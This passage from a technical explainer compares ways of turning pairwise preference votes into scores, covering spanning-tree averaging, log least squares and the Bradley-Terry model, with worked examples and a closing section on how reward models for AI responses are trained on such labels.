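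To apply it to labels, treat each label as an equation, $s_i - s_j = b_{ij}$. Fixing one score at 0 leaves $n-1$ unknowns, so each subset has $n-1$ labels. If the subset contains a cycle, the left-hand sides around the cycle sum to zero, so the equations are not independent and the determinant is 0. Otherwise, the subset is a spanning tree, and some item other than the fixed one appears in only one equation, with coefficient 1 or $-1$. Removing that item and its equation leaves a smaller tree, and repeating the step shows that the determinant is 1 or $-1$. Every spanning tree therefore gets a weight of 1 and every other subset gets 0, which gives Bozóki and Tsyganok's theorem.

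The general identity also answers a question that Bozóki and Tsyganok leave for later work, namely what happens when some pairs have more labels than others. Weighted least squares multiplies each equation by $\sqrt{m_{ij}}$, where $m_{ij}$ is the number of labels on the pair. The squared determinant of a tree then becomes the product of the label counts on its edges:

$$\text{weight of tree } T = \prod_{(i,j) \in T} m_{ij} .$$

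Suppose again that the vote for C over A in the running example is 60–40, with ten votes on each of the other pairs. The tree without C–A has weight $10 \times 10 = 100$, and the other two trees have weight $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$ each. The weighted average of A's lead over B is

$$\frac{100(1.386) + 1000(1.386) + 1000(-1.792)}{2100} = -0.127 ,$$

which is the same as the weighted least squares result.

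Some sensible-looking weightings of trees lack this property. Tsyganok and colleagues let experts answer on scales with different numbers of grades and give finer scales more weight. They weight a tree by the geometric mean of its edges' weights rather than their product. With the label counts above, their rule gives the trees weights of 10, 31.6 and 31.6, which puts A 0.014 ahead of B instead of 0.127 behind. The geometric mean shrinks the differences between trees, so the 100-vote pair has less influence than its sample size justifies. They wanted to weight the information in a scale, not the size of a sample, but anyone who wants the weighted least squares scores should use the product.

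Listing the trees is unnecessary if only the average matters. Bozóki and Tsyganok note that solving the Laplacian system is faster unless the graph has very few trees, and Lundy and colleagues consider listing every tree practical only for fewer than nine items. The average helps explain the least squares scores but doesn't change them. Any further gain has to come from the differences between the trees.

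### Hartvigsen's table

Lundy and colleagues illustrate those differences with a complete table of four items that they take from Hartvigsen (2005), in *Representing the strengths and directions of pairwise comparisons*:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1 | 6/5 | 2 |
| **3** | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 | 3 |
| **4** | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The labels contain no cycle, since item 1 beats all the others, item 2 beats 3 and 4, and item 3 beats 4. But the ratios are inconsistent. Removing the label between items 2 and 3 gives the earlier table with one gap. The remaining labels imply that item 2 is 2/3 as good as item 3, whether we go through item 1 or item 4, but the direct label is 6/5.

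The table has 16 spanning trees. Eight of them leave out the direct label between items 2 and 3, and all eight give the same weights, because the other five labels are consistent. The remaining eight contain the direct label and rank item 2 above item 3:

| Number of trees | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
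| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.386 | 0.432 | 0.167 |

The row geometric mean gives the same final line, as it must. It ranks item 3 above item 2, against the direct label.

Lundy and colleagues call that order incorrect because the order 1, 2, 3, 4 agrees with the direction of every label, but their own average also ranks item 3 above item 2. Hartvigsen proposed a method that always preserves an order that agrees with every label, when one exists. It uses a linear program (an optimisation with linear constraints) and considers both the direction and the strength of each comparison.

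Whether that is a mistake depends on which part of a label we trust. If people are reliable about which item is better but vague about how much, the directions should come first, and Hartvigsen is right. If the errors in the log ratios are independent and equally large, item 3 should rank higher. The direct label puts item 2 ahead by $\log 1.2 = 0.182$. Each of the two indirect routes puts it behind by 0.405 but adds up two errors, so each deserves half the weight of the direct label. The weighted average is

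$$\frac{1(0.182) + \tfrac12(-0.405) + \tfrac12(-0.405)}{2} = -0.112 ,$$

or a ratio of 0.894, which matches the table's $0.386/0.432$. A label of 6/5 is also so close to a tie that a small slip could have reversed it. "Wrong" therefore seems too strong for ratio judgements. For labels that record only which response is better, there are no measured ratios to outweigh the directions, and breaking an order that fits every label is much harder to defend.

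### Sampling trees and counting their winners

Greco and colleagues count how often each result occurs across the trees instead of averaging them. Their pairwise winning index is the share of trees in which one item scores higher than another, and their rank acceptability index is the share in which an item takes a given rank. In Hartvigsen's table, item 2 has a winning index of 50% over item 3, and item 1 has a rank acceptability index of 100% for first place.

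Large problems have too many spanning trees to list, so Greco and colleagues sample them with a random walk. The walk starts at any item and repeatedly moves to a random item that has been compared with the current one. Each time it reaches a new item, it keeps the edge it took to get there. Once it has visited every item, the kept edges form a spanning tree, and every tree is equally likely. The walk uses only pairs that have labels, so the method works unchanged on incomplete data.

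Estimating a share to within $\lambda$ takes about $z^2/(4\lambda^2)$ sampled trees, where $z$ is 2.58 for 99% confidence. At that confidence, estimating it to within one percentage point takes 16,641 trees. The required sample does not grow with the total number of trees, just as the sample needed for a poll hardly depends on the population of a large country.

Their main case study concerns a telecommunications network for rural areas, with four options and six groups of criteria. It uses one table of ratios for the criteria and one for the options under each criterion. Greco and colleagues draw a tree from each table, use the criteria tree to weight the scores from the other trees, and rank the options by their weighted totals. The tables allow $6^4 \times 16^6$ combinations of trees, or about 21.7 billion. They drew 20 samples of 20,000 combinations each, and the indices varied little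 between samples, with standard deviations of at most 0.005.

The row geometric mean ranks satellite first with 29.8% of the weight and microwave second with 28.4%. In the samples, microwave beat satellite 51% of the time and came first in 47.3% of combinations, against 45.3% for satellite. The top two swap places because an option can win slightly more often but lose by larger margins. Fibre-optic cable and power lines came first in only 4.9% and 2.5% of combinations.

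Counting winners ignores the size of each lead within a tree. In the running example, A beats B in two of the three trees, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so all the winning indices around the cycle are 67%. Each item takes each rank once, so the rank acceptability indices are all 33%. Both sets of indices would be the same if the votes had been 51–49, or 99–1, on every pair, so for three items in a cycle they show only that there is a cycle.

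### Are the trees mindsets?

Greco and colleagues interpret each tree's scores as one "mindset" of the person who gave the labels. On this view, someone who contradicts themselves may hold several coherent sets of preferences at once, and averaging them hides this. They cite findings from behavioural economics that people's preferences depend on context. Lundy and colleagues similarly describe the person behind Hartvigsen's table as in at least two minds about items 2 and 3.

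But a person with a single mindset who made one mistake would produce the same pattern. Suppose the person always thought item 2 was 2/3 as good as item 3 and once answered 6/5 by mistake. The other five labels would be consistent, and the 16 trees would form the groups in the table above. The 50% split would reflect only how many trees contain the mistaken label.

That number depends on the size of the table. In a complete table of $n$ items with one wrong label, a share $2/n$ of the spanning trees contains that label. One wrong label therefore produces a 50–50 split among four items and a 20–80 split among ten. The shares don't measure how strongly a person holds each view, because adding six unrelated items should not change that.

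Individual trees are also extreme ways to resolve a contradiction. Szádoczki and Bozóki (2024), in *Geometric interpretation of efficient weight vectors*, study efficient weights, meaning that no other weights fit one label better without fitting another worse. With three items, the efficient weights of an inconsistent table fill a triangle. Its corners are the weights from the three trees, and the geometric mean lies inside it. Each corner fits two labels perfectly and puts the whole contradiction on the third. With four items, the weights from path-shaped trees are at corners of the efficient region, and those from star-shaped trees are also on its boundary. A person could have views at one of those corners, but it would be odd if their views were always there.

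Long paths make individual trees even noisier. This calculation assumes each log ratio is the true score difference plus an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a tree links two items by a path of $d$ labels, its estimate of their score difference has variance $d\sigma^2$. In a random tree on ten items, the path between two given items has 2.96 labels on average. Averaging the estimates from all the trees reduces the variance to $2\sigma^2/n$, or $0.2\sigma^2$. The expected variance between trees is therefore about $2.96\sigma^2 - 0.2\sigma^2 = 2.76\sigma^2$.

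The spread between trees is therefore not the standard error of the average, and the two move in opposite directions as a complete table grows:

| Items | Typical spread between trees | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82σ | 0.82σ |
| 4 | 1.06σ | 0.71σ |
| 10 | 1.66σ | 0.45σ |
| 100 | 3.4σ | 0.14σ |

Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of trees doesn't fix this, because the trees aren't independent measurements. Ten items have 100 million trees, all built from the same 45 labels. The division would give about 0.0002σ, which is far too small.

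The winning index has the same problem. Greco and colleagues describe it to practitioners as "the probability that one is genuinely preferred over the other." Suppose there are ten items with normally distributed errors, and one item's true score is $\sigma$ higher than another's. The least squares scores put these two in the right order about 99% of the time, but the better item's winning index would average only about 74%, because many trees compare the two through long, noisy paths.

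With sparse data, the index can mislead in the opposite direction. If the comparison graph is itself a tree, it has only one spanning tree, so every winning index is 0 or 100% unless two items tie. More generally, if one label is the only link between two groups of responses, every spanning tree contains it. Every comparison across the groups then depends on that label, but the spread between trees doesn't reflect any uncertainty about it. Greco and colleagues present the method's ability to run on incomplete data as an advantage, but having fewer labels can make the indices look more certain.

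The word "mindset" fits even less well when the labels come from several people. Tsyganok and colleagues give an extreme example in which one expert compares items 1 and 2, another compares 2 and 3, and a third compares 3 and 4. Their three labels form a spanning tree and are enough to score all four items, but none of the experts expressed the resulting ranking. Votes on AI outputs raise the same problem because different annotators may label different pairs.

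Some people may really be in two minds, but the trees alone can't distinguish them from people who answered carelessly. Greco and colleagues' tests show that random sampling reproduces the indices from full enumeration to within about one percentage point, but they don't show whether a person holds two views. Asking the same person the same questions again would be a better test, because a real second view should reappear and a slip usually should not.

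### The case for keeping the spread

Greco and colleagues have a more practical argument that doesn't depend on mindsets. A single set of scores looks equally definite whether the labels behind it agree or conflict. In their smaller example, Saaty's choice between three schools, the single scores are 0.38 for school B, 0.37 for A and 0.25 for C. But across all 944,784 combinations of trees, A beats B 51% of the time, and C comes first in only 432 combinations. The labels therefore almost rule out C but do not settle the choice between A and B. In the telecommunications study, the combinations similarly separate two weak options from two strong ones that are nearly tied.

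The spread can also reveal problems that a summary number misses. Hartvigsen's table has a consistency ratio (Saaty's measure of inconsistency) of 0.016, far below Saaty's usual limit of 0.1, so an analyst following that rule would accept the table. But sorting the trees into groups draws attention to items 2 and 3. Lundy and colleagues suggest showing a person all the trees that contain a particular label, so that the person can see how the label affects the scores and revise it if necessary.

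Tsyganok and colleagues also go back to the experts. They assume that there is a true set of ratios, so they treat disagreement among trees as error that further questions should reduce, whereas Greco and colleagues treat it as information about the person's preferences. Like Saaty's revisions, both approaches need someone who can answer again.

Least squares can do part of this diagnosis without any trees. In Hartvigsen's table, the least-squares error on the log scale is 0.294 for the label between items 2 and 3, zero for the label between items 1 and 4, and 0.147 in size for the other four, so the suspicious label, between items 2 and 3, is easy to find. The trees also show what the scores would be with and without that label, but refitting the scores after deleting it gives much the same information.

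For a developer with votes on AI responses, a wide spread is a reasonable signal to collect more labels on a prompt or reread the responses. But the size of the spread should not be treated as an error bar on the reward scores, nor a winning index of 74% as a 74% chance that one response is better. The spread and the index both depend on the number of items and on which pairs people happened to compare, and neither depends on the vote counts unless the trees are weighted.

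## How does the Bradley-Terry model turn votes into scores, and how does it differ from least squares?

Log least squares and spanning-tree averaging both start by reducing the votes on each pair to one number, the log-odds. With the Bradley-Terry model we skip that step and look for the scores that would make the actual votes most probable. Under the model, item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability

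$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} = \frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j},$$

where $w_i = e^{s_i}$ is the item's weight, as before. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance, and a gap of 1.386 gives the stronger one 80%.

### Expected wins equal observed wins

Let $y_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and $m_{ij}$ the number of votes on the pair. If the votes are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of their separate probabilities. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, simplifies to

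$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i<j}\big[\,y_{ij}(s_i-s_j) - m_{ij}\log(1+e^{s_i-s_j})\,\big].$$

Maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that make this as large as possible. Differentiating with respect to $s_i$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\sum_j m_{ij}\,p_{ij} = \sum_j y_{ij} .$$

The right-hand side is the number of wins item $i$ got. The left-hand side is the number it would get on average under the model. So the fit reproduces every item's total wins, but not necessarily its wins against any particular opponent.

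In the running example, A has 12 wins, B has 10 and C has 8. The Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce these totals are 0.272, 0 and −0.272. The order is the same as with log least squares, which gave 0.327, 0 and −0.327, but the gaps are smaller. With the Bradley-Terry scores, A's expected wins are 5.67 out of ten votes against B and 6.33 out of ten against C, which add up to 12. The voters gave it 8 and 4.

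| Pair | Observed | Log least squares | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 58% | 57% |
| B over C | 80% | 58% | 57% |
| A over C | 40% | 66% | 63% |

Neither method comes close to the votes on any pair, because the votes form a cycle and scores can't.

### Zermelo's iteration and a faster one

The equations usually have no closed-form solution. Zermelo's approach was to rearrange them and repeat. The expected wins of item $i$ are $w_i$ times a sum, so dividing by that sum gives an update:

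$$w_i' = \frac{\sum_j y_{ij}}{\sum_j m_{ij}/(w_i+w_j)} .$$

Start with any positive weights, update each item in turn, and continue until nothing changes. The method is reliable but slow.

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, starts from the same condition but groups the terms differently:

$$w_i' = \frac{\sum_j y_{ij}\,w_j/(w_i+w_j)}{\sum_j y_{ji}/(w_i+w_j)} .$$

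In the running example, all weights start equal. Zermelo's rule moves A's weight to 1.2, and Newman's moves it to 1.5, which is A's 12 wins divided by its 8 losses. After one pass through all three items, A leads C by 0.347 with Zermelo's rule and by 0.500 with Newman's. A's final lead is 0.543.

Newman proved that both rules reach the same scores, and measured how many passes each one needs. On synthetic data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's rule took 1,270 passes on average and the new one took 12. On five real datasets, the reduction ranged from a factor of 3.4, for plays in American football, to 41, for people's judgements of which of two photographed faces looked older. This difference matters when there are thousands of items, but not when there are only three responses to a prompt. Newton's method, the obvious alternative, is impractical for thousands of items because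 the time per step grows with the cube of the number of items.

### When no finite scores exist

Suppose two items are compared and the vote is 10–0. The condition requires $10\,p = 10$, but no finite score gap gives a probability of exactly 1. The likelihood of the votes is 0.11 if the winner's probability of winning a vote is 80%, 0.35 at 90% and 0.90 at 99%, so a larger gap always fits better. Least squares has the same problem, because the log-odds of 10–0 are also infinite.

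Ford found the general rule in 1957, and Butler and Whelan (2000) restate it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. The scores are finite unless we can split the items into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. Equivalently, there must be a chain of wins from every item to every other. The graph of comparisons must therefore be connected, because no chain of wins can link two groups that were never compared.

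A 10–0 pair may be harmless within a larger set. Suppose the vote for A over B in the running example is 10–0 instead of 8–2, and the other votes stay the same. B never beats A, but B sometimes beats C and C sometimes beats A, so a chain of wins still leads from B to A. A now has 14 wins out of 20, and B and C have 8 each. A's score is 0.847 higher than each of the others, which gives A a 70% chance of beating either one.

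Log least squares can't use this table as it stands, because one entry is infinite. The usual repair is to add a fraction of a vote to both sides of every pair. How much we add then matters a great deal for least squares and rather little for Bradley-Terry:

| Votes added to each side | A's lead over B, log least squares | A's lead over B, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.847 |
| 0.1 | 2.494 | 0.829 |
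| 0.5 | 1.499 | 0.762 |

When each pair has at most one label, Ford's rule allows finite Bradley-Terry scores only if the labels contradict one another, because a chain of wins from A to B and another back from B to A together contain a cycle. Labels that fit a perfect order therefore never have finite scores. Csató and Bozóki describe log least squares as potentially controversial for incomplete data without cycles, and the seven-item case in which it reversed a label is an example. Bradley-Terry avoids reversing that label only because it gives the winner a fitted probability of 1 and no usable score.

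Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, prove a sufficient condition for predicting that the scores will be finite. It combines how well the graph is connected with how close the compared items are in strength, since a pair of very unequal items rarely produces an upset. When the condition holds for $d$ items, Ford's rule fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt d$. This bound is 2% for 10,000 items but 63% for ten, so the result is of little use for the responses to a single prompt.

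### Repairs

*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives a small example that distinguishes between the possible repairs. Item 1 beat item 2 by 2–1, item 4 beat item 3 by 2–1, and item 1 beat item 4 once. No other pairs were compared. Items 1 and 2 never lost to items 3 or 4, so no finite scores exist.

One option is to accept this and report only what the data determine. Butler and Whelan sort the pairs by chains of wins. If chains run in both directions between two items, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run in only one direction, the probability is 1 for the item at the start of the chain. If there are no chains, the data don't determine it. In Yan's example, the fitted odds are 2 to 1 that item 1 beats item 2 and 2 to 1 that item 4 beats item 3, while items 1 and 2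 are certain to beat items 3 and 4. This approach adds no information to the data, but it doesn't produce one number per item, so it can't supply reward scores by itself.

Pseudo-counts do produce scores. Conner and Grant proposed in 2000 adding the same fraction of a win to both sides of every pair, including pairs that nobody compared. In Yan's example, the order is 1, 2, 4, 3 with a fraction of 0.1 and 1, 4, 2, 3 with a fraction of 0.5. At 0.5 the method adds six invented votes to the seven real ones, which is enough to change the order.

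Yan adds the fraction only to pairs that somebody compared. The order is then 1, 2, 4, 3 for all six fractions tried, from 0.001 to 2. But the size of the gaps between scores still depends on the fraction. The odds of item 1 over item 4 are 1,001 to 1 with the smallest fraction and 1.5 to 1 with the largest. This matters to anyone who wants to use score differences, though it may not matter to someone who needs only a ranking.

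A prior describes which scores are plausible before any votes are seen. Newman uses one in which an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Whelan pointed out that this has the same effect as giving each item one invented win and one invented loss against an average opponent. With this prior, a 10–0 vote between two items gives a score gap of 2.76, or a 94% chance for the winner. A single vote gives a gap of 1.06, or 74%. Both estimates seem reasonable given the evidence.

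The prior also gives finite scores when the graph is disconnected, because every item has now been compared with the same imaginary opponent. This is convenient but risky, because scores for items in separate pieces of the graph look comparable even though only the prior connects them.

Penalties, which reduce the likelihood when scores become extreme, are often the same thing under another name. Yan describes Mease's penalty for ranking American college football teams, which multiplies the likelihood by each team's chance of one win and one loss against a team with a score of zero. Mease used Thurstone's model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry. Another option is to limit all scores to a fixed range, but Bong and Rinaldo object that one rarely knows the right range in advance.

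The prior looks like the best default for sparse labels on AI responses. Its strength is easy to express as a number of votes, and it adds the same amount of artificial evidence to each item, no matter how many pairs were never compared.

### Errors in log-odds and errors in votes

Write $f_{ij}$ for the share of votes that $i$ won against $j$. The two methods then meet very similar conditions for each item. Least squares weighted by the number of votes gives the first, and Bradley-Terry gives the second:

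$$\sum_j m_{ij}\,\big(b_{ij} - (s_i-s_j)\big) = 0 , \qquad \sum_j m_{ij}\,(f_{ij} - p_{ij}) = 0 .$$

Both methods make the errors at each item cancel, but the errors are in log-odds for least squares and in vote share for Bradley-Terry. In the running example, where every pair has ten votes, least squares is off by 1.059 on each pair and Bradley-Terry by 23 percentage points.

The choice of unit matters most for lopsided votes. Going from 90–10 to 99–1 moves nine votes, but it more than doubles the log-odds, from 2.20 to 4.60. Suppose A beats B by 99–1, C beats B by 90–10, and C beats A by 55–45. Unweighted least squares ranks A first, 0.67 ahead of C, because of the landslide against B. Bradley-Terry ranks C first, by just 0.02, because C has 145 wins and A has 144. (When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry always ranks items by total wins.)

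A few votes on one pair can therefore decide the least squares ranking. If two of the 99 people who preferred A had chosen B, the vote would have been 97–3 instead of 99–1, and its log-odds would have dropped from 4.60 to 3.48. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) shows that, in general, the variance of the observed log-odds is about $(\rho + 2 + 1/\rho)$ divided by the number of votes, where $\rho$ is the true odds on the pair. The numerator is 4 at even odds, 6.25 at odds of 4 and 101 at odds of 99.

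Weighting by this variance brings least squares closer to maximum likelihood. To see why, look at one pair's contribution to the log-likelihood as a function of the score gap $d$. It has its peak at the observed log-odds $b_{ij}$, and near the peak it is roughly a parabola:

$$\text{constant} - \tfrac12\, m_{ij} f_{ij}(1-f_{ij})\,(d-b_{ij})^2 .$$

Maximising a sum of such parabolas is weighted least squares. The weight $m_{ij}f_{ij}(1-f_{ij})$ is the reciprocal of the variance estimate from the earlier section, which was one over the wins plus one over the losses. Each vote contributes 0.25 to the weight if the pair is evenly split, 0.16 if it is split 80–20, and about 0.01 if it is split 99–1.

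Least squares closely approximates Bradley-Terry when there are many votes and they roughly fit a single set of scores. For example, 100 votes per pair might split 60–40 for A over B, 62–38 for B over C and 70–30 for A over C. Bradley-Terry, variance-weighted least squares and unweighted least squares then all put A ahead of B by 0.390. For A's lead over C, the first two methods give 0.865 and unweighted least squares gives 0.863.

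The approximation can fail in two ways. With one label on a pair, the observed share is 0 or 1, so the peak is at infinity, the weight is zero, and there is no parabola to use. The approximation can also fail when votes are contradictory. In the running example, variance-weighted least squares puts A ahead of B by 0.195, and Bradley-Terry by 0.272, because the fitted gaps are far from the peaks, where the parabola no longer follows the likelihood. Adding more votes that split in the same proportions wouldn't change either result.

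Bradley-Terry automatically gives less weight to rarely compared pairs, because it counts votes rather than pairs. If C beats A by 60 votes to 40 and each of the other pairs has ten votes, the scores are −0.134 for A, 0 for B and 0.134 for C. Least squares weighted by the number of votes gives almost the same scores (−0.127, 0 and 0.127), but unweighted least squares still ranks A first.

The theory points the same way. Hendrickx and colleagues assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true and that every compared pair has the same number of votes. They prove that unweighted log least squares is then close to the best any method can do, leaving aside logarithmic factors and the spread of the true scores. But their guarantee needs many votes on each pair, and in a complete graph the required number grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry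 model under general comparison graphs*, show that maximum likelihood recovers the true scores as the number of items grows even with a single vote on each compared pair, if the graph is well enough connected and the true scores stay within a bounded range. So when labels are spread thinly over many pairs, maximum likelihood is the safer choice. (How the errors depend on the graph is a matter for the section on choosing pairs.)

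### When graded labels suit least squares

Least squares is much easier to justify when a label records a margin. A grade such as "much better", coded as a number, is already a noisy measurement of a score difference, so there is no need to infer the difference from how often people disagree. In *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data*, Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024) model each such label as the true score difference plus an error that averages zero.

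The least squares scores are then right on average. A connected graph with one label per pair is enough to compute them, even without a chain of wins in both directions. As with log ratios, least squares is the maximum likelihood method if the errors are independent and normal with equal variance.

If ten people all call A slightly better than B, least squares on the grades puts A one small step ahead. Bradley-Terry, fitted to the same labels reduced to binary votes, makes the gap infinite, even though all ten people called the difference slight.

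Least squares assumes that margins add up, but a scale with a top grade can prevent that. If the top grade is 3, and A should beat B by 3 and B should beat C by 3, annotators can't record that A should beat C by 6. Binary labels coded as +1 and −1 are an extreme case, because their average is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of +1 labels, and this can never exceed 1 however far apart the items are. Least squares therefore suits graded labels when most differences fall well inside the scale and the steps between grades are roughly equal. If annotators use the top grade for a large share of pairs, it may be better to keep only which item they preferred and fit Bradley-Terry.

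### Ties and the order of presentation

The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did. Butler and Whelan note that this breaks the model's assumption that a vote has two outcomes, but can work well if the aim is only to estimate strengths and not probabilities. Counting ties this way also makes infinite scores less likely, because each side gets a partial win. For example, nine wins and a tie become 9.5 wins to 0.5, or odds of 19 to 1.

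Davidson's model of 1970 gives ties a probability of their own. A win for $i$, a win for $j$ and a tie occur in the ratio

$$w_i : w_j : \nu\sqrt{w_i w_j} ,$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are overall. For a given $\nu$, ties are most likely between equal items. If we ignore them, what remains is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The fit now matches each item's expected points to its observed points, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

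Suppose A gets six votes, B gets two, and two people call it a tie. Counting each tie as half a win for each item gives 7–3 and a lead of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847. Davidson's model, fitted to this pair alone, gives A odds of 3 to 1 and a lead of ln 3 ≈ 1.099, because its tie parameter $\nu$ can account for the ties completely. With many pairs, $\nu$ has to fit all of them at once, so an unusually large number of ties on one pair is evidence that its items are close. Rao and Kupper's model instead assumes that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold. Yan fitted both models to a season of American football and got nearly the same strengths, but the season had only one tie, so the result is weak evidence that the models agree when ties are common.

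The item a person sees first may have an advantage unrelated to its quality. The standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the first item's weight by a constant, which we estimate along with the scores. In sport, the same constant represents home advantage. Singh and colleagues find that least squares can ignore this effect without biasing the scores if every pair appears equally often in each order, which is easy to arrange when collecting labels.

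### Other curves between score gaps and win rates

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function to turn a score gap into a win probability, while Thurstone's model uses the cumulative normal distribution. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) treats both as members of one family, in which the curve $F(s_i-s_j)$ only has to be strongly log-concave.

Hamilton and colleagues report that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models usually give very similar fits. In the running example, the Thurstone scores for A, B and C are 0.170, 0 and −0.170, on a different scale from the Bradley-Terry scores, but both models give A a 56.7% chance of beating B and a 63.3% chance of beating C. Their predictions differ more when we extrapolate from lopsided pairs. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the predicted odds of A beating C are 81 to 1 under Bradley-Terry and about 192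 to 1 under Thurstone. We would need many votes between A and C to tell which prediction is closer.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates the curve relating score gap to win rate from the data. The procedure starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. It then holds the scores fixed and sorts the compared pairs by score gap. Wherever a larger gap has a lower win rate, it averages the neighbouring win rates until the curve never falls. It then alternates between refitting the scores using the new curve and re-estimating the curve.

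Each round either improves the fit to the training data or leaves it unchanged, but after the first round the scores may settle at a solution that isn't the best one, and too many rounds cause overfitting. Yamasaki therefore chose the number of rounds by testing on held-out pairs. On synthetic data whose true curve was not logistic, the method usually predicted new pairs and ranked the players somewhat better than Bradley-Terry. With 25 votes per pair, the rank correlation with the held-out results rose from about 0.79 to about 0.80. Results on football, baseball and tennis data also improved in many settings, though for football and baseball this was mainly when training data were scarce.

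The gain is modest, and some of it may not come from the curve. Yamasaki suggests that the improvement on small datasets comes more from avoiding the ordinary fit's extreme scores than from correcting its curve. The ordinary fit had no prior, and adding one might have given some of the same improvement. The learned curve can also be flat at 50%, so two items with different scores count as tied. Yamasaki then ranks items by the sum of their predicted win probabilities instead of by score. This is a drawback for reward scores, because a score difference no longer translates into odds in a fixed way.

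No choice of curve can fix the running example, because its majorities form a cycle.

### What the derivations of Bradley-Terry justify

Hamilton and colleagues collect more than a dozen separate routes to the model. Besides Good's transitivity of odds, these include:

- Luce's choice axiom, by which the relative chance of choosing A over B doesn't depend on what else is on offer
- a model in which people perceive each item's value with random error, if the errors follow an extreme-value distribution (normal errors give Thurstone's model)
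- the requirement that the votes contain no information about the scores beyond each item's number of wins
- maximum entropy, which means choosing the probabilities that reproduce each item's wins while assuming as little else as possible.

The Bradley-Terry model's many derivations don't prove that it is right. Hamilton and colleagues note that several of the axioms are close to restatements of each other. In 1983, Jech claimed to have found the "one and only one correct way" to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues call a little bold.

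The third item on the list shows how close these two derivations are. If three votes form a cycle, A over B, B over C and C over A, reversing all of them still leaves A, B and C with one win each. If only the number of wins matters, the two cycles must therefore be equally probable, which is Good's condition. So the two derivations aren't independent reasons to believe in the model, and data that violate one also violate the other.

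The vote shares in the running example violate the axioms, since they make one cycle 24 times as probable as the other. Some of that difference could be chance, because each pair has only ten votes. No derivation can show that the voters behave as the axioms require.

The maximum entropy argument, by contrast, doesn't assume that voters follow the Bradley-Terry model. It supports the model as a cautious summary of how often each item won, however the votes were produced. But it still relies on a choice to preserve win totals, and it doesn't show that 57% is a good estimate of how often people prefer A to B when eight out of ten voters chose A over B.

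## How do reward models use these labels in practice?

The Bradley-Terry fits so far give each item its own score, so they can't score an item that nobody compared. A reward model has to score responses that didn't exist when people made the labels, and it does so by computing the score from the text. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the usual loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) .$$

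Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the loss is the negative log-probability of the label under the Bradley-Terry model. Minimising the total loss over a dataset is therefore maximum likelihood again, with a neural network in place of a table of scores.

Liu and colleagues describe the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. This score is a weighted sum, $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where the vector $\phi(x,y)$ is the language model's internal summary of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B). Training only the weights $\eta$ is a logistic regression on the differences $\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$. Developers often train the language model's parameters too.

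The reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of other responses. Suppose the only feature in $\phi$ is whether a response gives an example. Ten prompts each have one response with an example and one without, and the response with the example wins eight of the ten labels. If every response had its own score, none of these pairs would have finite scores, because each is a 1–0 vote. With the shared feature, the ten labels act like an 8–2 vote on one pair, and the fitted weight is $\log 4 \approx 1.386$. Any new response with an example then scores 1.386 higher than one without.

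Features that depend only on the prompt cancel out of the difference between two responses' scores, so the network can't learn how responses to different prompts compare from labels that only compare responses to the same prompt.

### The comparison graph of a preference dataset

Chatbot arenas also use the Bradley-Terry model, but with far more data per item. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites an arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Giving each model a separate score works well with that much data. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ labels, and the comparison graph consists of separate edges.

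A single edge can't form a cycle, so these labels can't contradict one another within a prompt, whatever people's preferences are. They can still contradict one another across prompts. Suppose A, B and C in the running example are styles of answer instead of single responses. Thirty prompts each have two answers in different styles and one label, and the labels split 8–2, 8–2 and 6–4 as before. A reward model whose only feature is style then has the same likelihood as in the running example, so it gives the styles scores of 0.272, 0 and −0.272. The cycle is still in the data, but it looks like ordinary noise.

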